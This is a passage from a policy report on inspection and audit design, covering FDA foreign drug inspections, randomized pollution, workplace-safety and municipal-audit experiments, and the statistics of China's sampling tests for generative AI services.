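Clearing the backlog takes inspectors away from the factories with the highest risk scores. In fiscal 2024 the FDA planned shorter inspections at some low-risk sites to free up inspectors' time, and the planned share of visits to higher-risk sites rose for the first time since the pandemic began.

The main constraint on inspections is staff. Between November 2021 and June 2024, vacancies among drug investigators rose from 25 to 51. Over roughly the same period, the FDA hired 105 people into its general pool of about 230 investigator posts and lost 105 from it. Most of those who left moved to other jobs in the agency, many for the same salary and less travel. One investigator left home on a Thursday and spent 41 hours in transit to start an inspection in China on Monday.

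Constant turnover reduces inspection capacity by more than the number of vacant posts. New investigators usually need two to three years of experience before they can inspect foreign factories alone, and experienced colleagues have to spend time training them. In June 2024, 36 per cent of investigators in the general pool could not yet inspect foreign factories alone. Seven of the nine investigator posts in the China office were empty, as were four of the seven in India.

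GAO recommended that the FDA develop a plan to deal with travel, workload and work-life balance. In March 2026 the FDA replied that it was hiring and looking for ways to reduce the burden on individual investigators, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities* reports that the health department proposed cutting about 3,500 FDA jobs in 2025, and that details of the actual cuts were still unpublished that December.

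### What eight weeks' notice does to the evidence

As with food plants, the FDA is more likely to make surprise visits to American factories, while it has usually given foreign ones weeks of warning. FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022) gives practical reasons for the warning, including unreliable transport in remote areas and the need for an escort in restricted economic zones. In a trial comparing the two kinds of visit, the FDA counts eight weeks or more of warning as advance notice and 72 hours or less as unannounced.

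An announced inspection gives a factory time to prepare, so it is better evidence of what the factory can do than of what it normally does. A badly designed sterile room is hard to hide even with notice, but an inspector may see workers discarding failed test results only by arriving while it is happening. Foreign factories have also usually supplied the interpreter, so an inspector may hear workers' answers through someone the company chose.

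The FDA's trial of unannounced inspections began in India in March 2022 and later extended to China. The agency plans about 250 unannounced inspections and 250 announced ones, and will compare their costs and findings. By May 2024 it had started 114 in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. Travel restrictions, visas and Chinese national security laws slowed the work. For safety, the FDA also sends two investigators on each unannounced visit in the trial, whereas most foreign inspections used to have only one investigator.

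According to an internal review of the first phase in India, inspectors on two visits found another country's regulator already at the factory. One factory had gone out of business, and another, whose products the FDA was already blocking at the border, was not ready for inspection. The FDA concluded that it could work around such problems.

It is still unclear whether surprise visits find more violations. According to Pharma Manufacturing, the FDA was still evaluating interim results in January 2025, and it does not appear to have published a comparison since. Even the full trial may be too small to settle the question. In fiscal 2019, inspectors found violations serious enough for regulatory action in 13 per cent of all drug inspections. If that is the rate for announced visits, a trial with 250 inspections in each group has more than an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 23 per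 cent, but only about a one in four chance of detecting a rise to 17 per cent.

The FDA has expanded surprise visits without waiting for the answer. *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities*, a May 2025 announcement, presented the change as the end of a double standard that favoured foreign companies. Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, give figures for the FDA's offices in the two countries:

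| Office | Fiscal 2025 | Part of fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 139 inspections, 47% unannounced | 76 inspections, 87% unannounced |
| China | 192 inspections, 19% unannounced | 114 inspections, 61% unannounced |

These percentages imply that the India office made about 65 surprise visits in fiscal 2025 and 66 in part of fiscal 2026. The share of visits that were surprises rose mainly because announced visits fell from about 74 to 10. In China, surprise visits rose from about 36 to 70, while announced visits fell from about 156 to 44. The later figures cover an incomplete year, so the final totals will be higher. But if surprise visits still need two investigators, the FDA may be getting better evidence while inspecting fewer factories.

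Results by country cannot replace the trial, because the FDA chooses factories by risk and the groups are therefore not comparable. In fiscal 2025, 8 per cent of inspections in China led to the most serious classification, compared with 18 per cent in India and 22 per cent in the United States. One would expect this order if advance notice lets factories hide violations. But Xtalks' *Unannounced FDA Inspections Expand Abroad* reported the opposite pattern in 2025, with serious deficiencies more than twice as common overseas as in the United States.

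### One-day inspections

In April 2026 the FDA began testing one-day inspections at low-risk sites, including drug factories, food plants and clinical research sites. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Launches Pilot for Single Day Drug Facility Screenings* (2026) reports that Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the agency was using AI to identify suitable sites. FDA (2026) lists the criteria as product type, past inspection results and how the site operates. High-risk and complex sites do not qualify, and an investigator who finds a problem can stay longer.

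The FDA had completed about 46 of these inspections by late April. Most found nothing that required action, and inspectors extended some of the others. The agency planned to continue until the end of September and to use the results to improve its risk models.

Short visits would let the FDA see more sites, which would reduce the backlog and give low-risk factories more reason to expect an inspector. They can also reveal when a factory's work differs from its registration, which a risk score based on the registration cannot detect. Investigators can review records remotely before they arrive, then spend the day checking whether the factory works as described. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA announces one-day inspection pilot for low-risk facilities* attributes this approach to the consultancy Lachman.

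The argument against one-day visits is that they miss more. According to BioSpace, a full drug inspection covers at least four of six systems, such as production, laboratory controls and packaging, and an abbreviated one covers at least two. Serious cases can take weeks. The FDA's press release, which Mondaq described in mid-May as the main public source of details about the pilot, does not specify how many systems a one-day visit must cover. If inspectors always skip the same system, extra visits will never find the problems there. Inspectors can stay longer, but that option helps only if they find a reason to use it on the first day.

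Travel time weakens the case for short visits. If a full inspection takes five days, a one-day visit needs to detect only a fifth as much to be worthwhile. If each trip adds two days of travel, the full inspection takes seven days and the short visit three, so the short visit must detect about 43 per cent as much. Short visits are therefore easier to justify near an investigator's home than in India, unless the investigator can combine several on one trip.

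The early results are weak evidence about what inspectors miss on short visits, because the FDA chose sites where it expected to find few problems. The measures it has announced are the length of inspections, how often inspectors extend them and how useful the findings are for risk-based decisions, none of which counts missed violations. The FDA could find out what inspectors miss by sending a second team to fully inspect a random sample of sites that had just passed. Without that check, a one-day visit could do harm if the Site Selection Model counts it as equal to a full inspection, because the site would drop down the list after only a brief examination.

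### Whether inspections predict recalls

An inspection is useful for targeting only if its result helps predict future quality. The best evidence comes from medical device factories, which the FDA also inspects. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah, 2017) compared inspection results with later recalls, using 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 factories between 2000 and 2006.

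A good inspection result predicted a 31 per cent lower risk of recall than a bad one when the investigator was visiting the factory for the first time, but the result did not predict recalls when the investigator had been there before.

The risk of a recall also rose when the same investigator returned to a factory, whatever the result of the inspection. It was 21 per cent higher after the investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57 per cent higher after the third. Florida's restaurant inspectors reported fewer violations on repeat visits, but the restaurants may have improved. Recalls measure quality separately from inspections, and their increase suggests that familiar investigators miss problems or that factories become less careful when they know who is coming.

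Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017) reports the researchers' estimate that never sending the same investigator back would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel. That would be cheap, but the estimate holds only if investigators' familiarity with a factory causes the recalls. The FDA did not assign investigators at random, and if managers tended to send the same person back to a troubled factory, recalls would be more common after repeat visits even if familiarity did no harm. The figure for third visits also comes from only 171 inspections. A recall is an imperfect sign of poor quality, since a company that monitors its products closely may find more reasons to recall them.

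Rotation could be harder for drug factories abroad, where few investigators have enough experience to work alone. High turnover brings in investigators who are new to a factory, but many are also new to inspecting. Ball and colleagues' results favour investigators who are unfamiliar with the site, which is different from being inexperienced.

Differences between inspectors also weaken predictions. Pharma Manufacturing describes a congressional analysis of FDA inspectors who did at least ten inspections in India or China between 2014 and April 2024. Some found problems on all or nearly all of their visits, while others found almost none. They did not inspect the same factories, so some variation is natural. But as with Chicago's restaurant inspections, a risk score that uses past results will partly reflect who did the inspecting.

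The pandemic offers a rough test of what happens when inspections stop. *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023) describes an analysis of foreign inspections from 2012 to 2022, led by the economist Emily Cuddy, which suggested that the pause may have harmed drug quality. Simple violation rates cannot prove this. The share of all FDA drug inspections that led to the most serious classification rose from 13 per cent in fiscal 2019 to 30 per cent in fiscal 2021, but the FDA was concentrating on factories it already suspected, and the number of inspections with that classification did not rise.

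### Inspections by other regulators

The FDA can also cover more factories by using inspections that other countries have already done. Under a mutual recognition agreement, each regulator can rely on the other's reports once it has judged the other's inspections good enough. The FDA has these agreements with the European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. If Irish inspectors have just examined a factory in Ireland, the FDA can read their report and send its own staff elsewhere.

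The FDA used European regulators' reports on factories in their own countries to replace about 100 of its own inspections in fiscal 2019 and almost 200 in fiscal 2023. The trend since then is unclear. GMP Publishing's *FDA* gives a record 198 partner inspections for fiscal 2024, while the FDA's quality report gives 61 for fiscal 2025. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counts 392 routine inspections that the agency recognised that year, but it also covers animal drugs and more kinds of biological product.

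None of those 392 was in India or China, which together have nearly 40 per cent of the foreign factories. The FDA has no mutual recognition agreement with either country because it doubts their regulators' capacity. It can use European reports on factories there, but it did so fewer than five times in fiscal 2023. European regulators inspect less often in those countries than the FDA does. Many factories make drugs for Europe and America on separate production lines, so a clean report on the European line is not much use to the FDA.

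Even a trusted regulator may check a different set of products than the FDA does. Sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste count as drugs in the United States but as cosmetics in Europe. Outside the agreements, the FDA has to assess each report individually, and one regulator's report was only three pages long.

The FDA can also require a factory to send records, which avoids travel but otherwise takes about as long as an inspection. A live video tour is voluntary, and the factory controls the camera. Investigators told GAO that they generally prefer to go in person.

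The trips that the FDA avoids by relying on European reports are mostly to Europe, so a larger share of its remaining foreign trips are to India and China. FDA officials say these long journeys drive investigators to leave.

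## Field experiments with factory, workplace and town inspections

Authorities mostly send inspectors where they expect trouble, so ordinary inspection records are a poor guide to whether inspections work. In testimony to a congressional committee, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) points out that safety inspectors often visit workplaces after an accident or a complaint. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have more injuries than uninspected ones, although the inspections did not cause the extra injuries.

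By contrast, comparing the same workplace before and after a visit overstates the benefit of inspection, because injury rates usually fall after a sudden rise, whether or not an inspector comes. Suppose a factory normally has 10 injuries a year but has 20 in one bad year, which prompts a visit. If it returns to 10 the next year, the inspection will appear to have halved injuries, even if it had no effect.

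Results from voluntary schemes can be similarly misleading. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, reports that members of its voluntary programme have injury rates far below the average for their industries. But a firm needs a below-average rate to join. Levine imagines 100 average firms that adopt the programme's methods. Even if the methods are useless, some of the firms will have fewer injuries by luck. Only those firms can join, so all the members will seem to have improved.

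Random assignment avoids these problems. If inspectors visit a randomly chosen group, the visited and unvisited groups are alike on average beforehand, and any later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the inspections.

### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

The pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, oversees about 20,000 plants. Under a court-ordered scheme that began in 1996, some of the plants most likely to pollute must also hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to both the plant and the regulator.

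Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the price. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees, then worth roughly $500, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At these prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

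Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, to a reformed system for the audits of 2009 and 2010. The other 240 stayed under the old system.

In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which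 kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. The clearest evidence of false reporting came from readings of particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases. The table gives the share of readings that were just within the legal limit (75 to 100 per cent of the limit).

| | Auditors' reports | Independent re-checks |
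|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors seem to have invented readings low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely indicated compliance. The reform reduced the rate of false compliance reports by about 80 per cent.

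In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system. This suggests that the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

Plants responded to the more honest audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. For a common measure of organic waste in water, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The fall came mainly from water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system affect the estimate. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

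However, the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator rarely took severe action against them. When its own inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent.

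The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but the researchers did not randomize the bonuses separately. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, auditors could collect a higher fee and still skip the measurements. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Assigning auditors at random would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

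About 30 per cent of plants filed no audit in a typical year, under either system, and the worst polluters may have been among them. The experiment lasted only two years, and the people doing the re-checks could eventually start colluding with auditors. The researchers tentatively estimated the benefit at $7,300 per plant and the cost at $1,300, including plants' spending on reducing pollution. The regulator acted on the results. Its revised scheme of January 2015 adopted random allocation, fixed fees and re-checks by academic auditors, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

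The same conflict of interest exists in AI. Raji and colleagues found that many policy proposals relied on audits that AI companies would commission, pay for and control, and they cite HireVue, a hiring-software company that controlled the publication of a consultant's audit. How well the remedy would work in AI depends on how repeatable the measurements are. Two competent teams that sample the same outlet should get similar results, so a large gap is evidence of dishonesty or carelessness. But such teams may honestly disagree when they probe an AI model for dangerous behaviour, so accuracy bonuses would partly reward luck. Re-checks would be more informative for standard tests on a fixed version of a model.

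Auditors also need time to learn how a complicated organisation works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in fields such as financial auditing should last longer than a year. The reform does not relieve a shortage of auditors either, because re-checking a fifth of the readings added work.

### Doubling the number of inspections

The second Gujarat experiment, which overlapped with the first, tested whether the regulator's own staff could reduce pollution by visiting more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) studied 960 plants and doubled the inspection rate for a random half. The researchers required random assignment, so officials could not direct the extra visits to plants they suspected.

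Plants with twice as many inspections complied only slightly more often than the others, and their average emissions did not clearly fall.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting of the extra inspections. Without the experiment, officials used their discretion to inspect half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit the plants they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits that officials chose. Since the regulator reserved its most severe penalties for those violators, most of the extra inspections uncovered problems that were unlikely to lead to a severe penalty.

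The researchers modeled the regulator's decisions to separate the effect of more visits from the effect of choosing them at random. In the model, the regulator has imperfect information about how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where it expects the largest reduction. The researchers used the experiment to estimate the model's key numbers, including how plants respond to additional visits. They then simulated other ways of allocating the same number of inspections and found that the visits officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as random ones would have.

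This is strong evidence against choosing every inspection at random when the aim is to reduce harm quickly. By this estimate, an authority that gave up its discretion would need at least three times as many inspectors to achieve the same reduction. But the estimate comes from a simulation and depends on the model, because no group of plants in the experiment received extra visits that officials were free to allocate.

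The officials had this advantage despite poor information. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator knew little about how much most plants polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Even poor information was useful because pollution was so uneven. If a few plants pollute at ten times the limit, an official who can roughly guess which ones they are will easily outperform random selection.

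The result should carry over to fields where a small number of subjects cause much of the harm, inspectors have some idea who they are, and the authority will punish them. New AI models may not meet the second condition. Officials in Gujarat had dealt with the same plants for years, but a newly released model has no track record, and its developer may not have one either. Where officials have no useful signal, targeting is no better than random selection. It may even be worse, because officials who choose whom to inspect can avoid inspecting their friends.

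Nor do the findings make random inspections useless, since the researchers needed them to work out how much the regulator's discretion was worth.

Together, the two experiments also suggest that pollution in Gujarat depended more on the quality of the regulator's information than on the number of visits. Honest reports from private auditors led the dirtiest plants to cut their pollution, while doubling official inspections had little effect. The comparison is imprecise because the experiments used different samples and methods.

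### Random safety inspections in California

OSHA is responsible for about 8 million workplaces, and according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), it and its state partners have the resources to visit fewer than 1 per cent of them. Between 1996 and 2006, California's state regulator chose some of its inspections at random from workplaces in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) used these random inspections for the study that Levine presented to Congress, comparing 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that had been eligible but not selected. They matched each pair by industry and region and, where they had a choice of matches, by number of employees.

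Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined.

The study measured injuries through insurance claims because the injury logs that employers must keep would have been misleading. Inspectors often find gaps in these logs and tell employers to keep better records, so a workplace can appear more dangerous after an inspection only because it records more of its injuries. After OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled. Any study of AI inspections that relied on developers' own incident reports would have the same problem.

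The study found no sign of the job losses that critics of OSHA often blame on inspections. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others. The estimated effects on employment and payroll were close to zero and fairly precise. The estimate for sales was imprecise, and the data are consistent with a fall of up to 8 per cent.

Levine calculated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. That range relies on a survey in which many executives said that every dollar of direct injury costs leads to another two to five dollars of indirect costs, such as lost production. The estimate of direct savings alone, about $33,000 over five years, is more reliable.

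The study measures only specific deterrence, the effect of an inspection on the inspected firm. Employers in the comparison group knew they might be inspected too. If that made them more careful, the programme's total benefit was larger than the difference between the groups. The sample was limited to single-site firms in hazardous industries with at least ten employees. An inspection would probably prevent fewer injuries in an office.

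California's inspectors looked for hazards that they could recognise and that employers knew how to fix, such as missing guards on machines. The result can carry over to another field only if inspections there also find problems with known remedies. An evaluator who finds that an AI model sometimes deceives its users may not be able to tell the developer how to stop the deception.

### How many more injuries better targeting could prevent

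A later federal programme provided a much larger experiment. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA used it to aim inspections at workplaces with high injury rates. Each year, OSHA used a survey of 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces to compile a list of about 3,500 with the highest rates and a second list of about 7,000 with the next highest. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, a computer randomly selected as many as the office could manage. Inspectors arrived unannounced, and employers did not know beforehand that they were on a list.

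In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used the lists from 2001 to 2010. Their sample contains 16,141 entries, some for the same workplace in different years. The computer had selected 6,977 of these entries for inspection. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. That percentage is close to the figure for California, though the study covered a different regulator and larger workplaces.

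The local offices did not follow the draw perfectly. Within four years, they had inspected 78 per cent of the workplaces the computer selected and 28 per cent of those it did not. The raw difference between the two groups therefore understates the effect of an inspection.

The researchers then asked what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections. They trained machine-learning models on data from the experiment and tested two rules for choosing workplaces. One rule picked those where the models predicted the most injuries, and the other picked those where the models predicted that an inspection would prevent the most injuries.

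An inspection may prevent more injuries at a less dangerous workplace. Suppose one factory would have 40 serious injuries over five years without an inspection, and an inspection would prevent 5 per cent of them. A second factory would have 20, and an inspection would prevent 20 per cent. Inspecting the second factory would prevent four injuries, compared with two at the first. The first may have hazards that are hard to remove, or managers who ignore advice.

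Choosing workplaces by the number of injuries an inspection would prevent could have averted up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's inspections did. The simpler rule of choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries did nearly as well. In a separate test on the lists from 2007 to 2010, the simpler rule did at least as well, and the difference was well within the range of chance. An authority can therefore get most of the benefit by predicting harm accurately, without predicting how each subject will respond to a visit.

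OSHA's lists were already a form of risk-based selection, but they left a lot of room for improvement. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024), in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, explain that a workplace with a bad record may no longer be among the most dangerous. OSHA's lists relied on injuries from two years earlier, and some workplaces were listed because of one unlucky year and would have improved even without an inspection. Such improvements also make simple before-and-after comparisons misleading.

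These gains are also simulated, and a model can look good in hindsight because it was trained on the outcomes it is supposed to predict. To check for this, Johnson and colleagues trained models only on the 2001 to 2006 lists and used them to choose workplaces from the 2007 to 2010 lists. The benefits were similar. It is harder to know whether employers would behave differently if OSHA adopted the new rule. Employers report their own injuries, so a firm that understood the rule might report fewer. OSHA audits a random sample of the reports, and past audits found little misreporting.

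The federal study, like the second Gujarat experiment, supports the conclusion that good targeting prevents more harm than random selection. But the researchers could identify the better targets only because OSHA had chosen workplaces at random, much as the IRS needs random audits to recalibrate its risk scores.

The method also needs a measure of harm for every subject, inspected or not. OSHA had annual injury counts from tens of thousands of workplaces. AI regulators have no comparable count of the harm each model causes, so they cannot yet train or test this kind of rule.

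### Brazil's audit lottery

None of these experiments measured general deterrence, but Brazil's lottery of town audits made it possible to measure. In 2003 the federal comptroller, which checks how public money is spent, began choosing municipalities to audit through public lotteries. A typical draw selected 60 of the more than 5,000 eligible municipalities, which excluded the largest cities. The chance of selection was therefore just over 1 per cent per draw, and most years had several draws.

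After each draw, a team of federal auditors spends a week or two in the town. They examine how it has spent federal grants, visit building sites and talk to residents. The comptroller then publishes the findings and sends them to prosecutors. By early 2015 it had carried out more than 2,200 audits in over 1,900 municipalities.

In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used the lottery to measure how an audit affects later corruption. Corruption could be measured only in audited towns, so the researchers compared towns on their second audit with towns on their first, using about 1,000 audits from 2006 to 2013. Because towns were chosen by lot for both audits, the two groups should otherwise have been alike. Towns on their second audit had 8 per cent less corruption.

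An audit also made later legal action, such as a police operation or a conviction, about 20 per cent more likely. This suggests that fear of prosecution contributed to the fall in corruption, but voters could have contributed too. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) found that when the comptroller published evidence of corruption before an election, voters were less likely to re-elect the mayors responsible, especially in towns with a local radio station.

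To separate the two influences, Avis and colleagues built a model of how mayors weigh the gains from corruption against the risks. Brazilian mayors cannot serve more than two terms in a row, so second-term mayors cannot seek immediate re-election. Comparing them with first-term mayors helps to show how much voters matter. According to the model, most of the reduction came from the risk of consequences other than losing an election, above all legal punishment. That conclusion is less certain than the 8 per cent figure, because the lottery decided which towns were audited but not which mayors faced prosecutors or voters.

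Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, studied the effect of the threat of an audit. In 2009 the comptroller told 120 randomly chosen municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their risk of an audit to about 25 per cent, compared with roughly 5 per cent a year elsewhere. After that year, the researchers compared the 30 audited towns with 60 others that had faced the usual risk. The share of local purchasing contracts with irregularities was about 17 percentage points lower in the high-risk group.

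This is some of the best evidence of general deterrence from any field. The towns changed their behaviour before auditors arrived, and since the 30 towns the comptroller would visit were chosen by lot from the 120, the other 90 had presumably improved as well. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, with only 90 towns in the comparison. The warning also covered a single year, and towns might respond less to a permanent 25 per cent risk once they were used to it.

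Zamboni and Litschig found no effect of the audit threat on the quality of local health services, as measured by user surveys, or on compliance with the rules of Bolsa Família, a programme of cash payments to poor families. A rigged contract leaves documents that an auditor can check and a prosecutor can use, but a clinic may be poorly run without breaking any rule. In the Danish and American tax studies, too, people complied best where the authority could easily prove a violation.

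An audit lottery can work elsewhere only if the people responsible know the odds and have something to lose, and if auditors can establish what happened from evidence that remains after the violation. Brazilian mayors could not easily escape the lottery, because the comptroller had a complete list of municipalities and a town cannot move or change its name to avoid a draw. An anonymous developer who releases an altered AI model could avoid an audit by relocating or using a new name.

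## China's sampling tests for generative AI services

Like Brazil's comptroller, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has a list it could draw from, in this case a list of generative AI services. A national standard for testing these services by sampling specifies how many questions to ask a model, how many answers may fail, and how to check its training data. Many of the failures that count under the standard are political, but the same statistics apply to any other kind.

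### Who has to file

Providers must file any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). They apply through the regulator's local office, and the national office completes the filing. If an application only calls a model already on the national list, usually through a programming interface, the provider registers it with the local office instead. A live product must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number.

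Both lists are growing quickly. The totals below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Date | Filed nationally | Registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
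| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In ten months the number of filed services grew by two-thirds, and the number of registered applications more than doubled. The regulator added 48 filings in January and February and 133 in September and October. Some of the newer filings cover models that run on phones. The regulator announced seven of these in July, including Apple Intelligence, according to Yicai's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026).

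Local registration saves work because evaluators can test a filed model once, even if 50 applications use it. But each application adds its own instructions, documents and filters, which can make the answers safer or more dangerous. The regulator's notices do not describe what local offices check. Local registration also depends on applications using the filed model unchanged. If a company trains the model further, the original test results may no longer apply.

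The lists cover public services, so a model that a company only uses internally or publishes for others to download would not normally appear on either list.

### The sampling plan

The test is part of GB/T 45654-2025, a standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, not mandatory, but one of its purposes is to support filing and registration. The table gives the main sample sizes and pass marks from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

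| What evaluators check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by machine | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, by machine | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
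| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

Before training, the provider checks a random sample from each source of data, such as a website, and must exclude the source if more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or what the standard calls "unhealthy". The provider samples the data again after collecting it. An evaluator later examines at least 10 per cent of the records of these checks, much as American inspectors review a sample of accounting firms' audits.

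Checking 4,000 training items by hand gives as precise a result for a collection of a billion items as for one of a million. A collection in which 95 per cent of the items are acceptable will pass fewer than one time in 400, while one at 97 per cent will pass almost every time. A collection of a billion documents that is 96 per cent acceptable can still pass, even though 40 million of them include prohibited content.

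The sample for the machine check, by contrast, grows with the collection. Ten per cent of a billion documents is 100 million, far more than a statistician would need, though machine checks cost little. A bigger problem is that the machine check uses keywords and classifiers (models that sort text or images into categories), the same kinds of tool that providers use to filter their training data. If a provider's filter misses a coded phrase, a similar checker will probably miss it too, however large the sample. The check by hand offers some protection against such misses.

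If the refusal test contained only questions a model should refuse, a model could pass by refusing everything. The second set contains questions it should answer, which cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender, age and health. A model therefore cannot pass by declining to discuss politics at all, and the main test still penalises politically unacceptable answers.

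### What counts as a failure

An answer fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks. Eight are classed as violations of socialist core values, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, encouraging separatism, and promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets. Seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, serious inaccuracy and unhelpful answers, apply to services with stricter requirements, such as medical information.

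The political categories also count heavily in the score. Evaluators draw the 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each core-values or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others. It therefore needs at least 400 questions on the eight core-values risks, but as few as 280 on the 14 commercial, personal-rights and reliability risks.

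A country that rejected this censorship could keep the sampling method and replace the list of risks, but it would also need clearer definitions. Two graders can easily disagree about whether an answer harms the national image, so the score depends partly on who grades it, as it did with Chicago's restaurant inspectors. The standard does call for written criteria for identifying each risk, which should reduce such disagreements.

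The pass mark would be harder to reuse. A 10 per cent failure rate may be tolerable for mildly offensive answers, but not for instructions that help someone make a biological weapon. The list has no separate category for biological weapons, hacking or a model that deceives its operators, though broad headings such as terrorism and national security could cover some of these. The sampling tests also examine the content a model generates, not the actions an AI agent takes, such as sending emails or running programs.

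### The pass curve for 1,000 questions

To pass the main test, a model needs at least 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000. This is acceptance sampling, like the FDA's Salmonella test, but with 100 failures allowed instead of none. If s is the model's true rate of acceptable answers across a very large bank of questions, its chance of passing is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 0 to 100 failures:

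Σ C(1000, k) × (1 − s)^k × s^(1000 − k), for k from 0 to 100

| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 87% | 0.2% |
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |
| 93% | over 99.9% |

The test reliably separates a model at 88 per cent from one at 92 per cent, but the result depends heavily on luck when a model is within a point of the pass mark. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a provider can draw a new sample for each attempt and report its best result, a model at 89 per cent has about a 60 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

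If the bank contains only the minimum 2,000 questions, the sample covers half of it, so the result is closer to the model's true rate on that bank than it would be with a larger bank. A model with a true rate of 88 per cent would then pass less than 0.5 per cent of the time.

All these figures assume that graders recognise every failure. If they miss a quarter of them, a model with a true rate of 88 per cent will appear to have a rate of 91 per cent, and its chance of passing will rise from 3 to 88 per cent. Grading mistakes of this size would matter much more than sampling error.

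The test is also poor at finding rare faults. If a fault appears once in 10,000 answers, the chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 is

1 − 0.9999^1000 = 9.5 per cent

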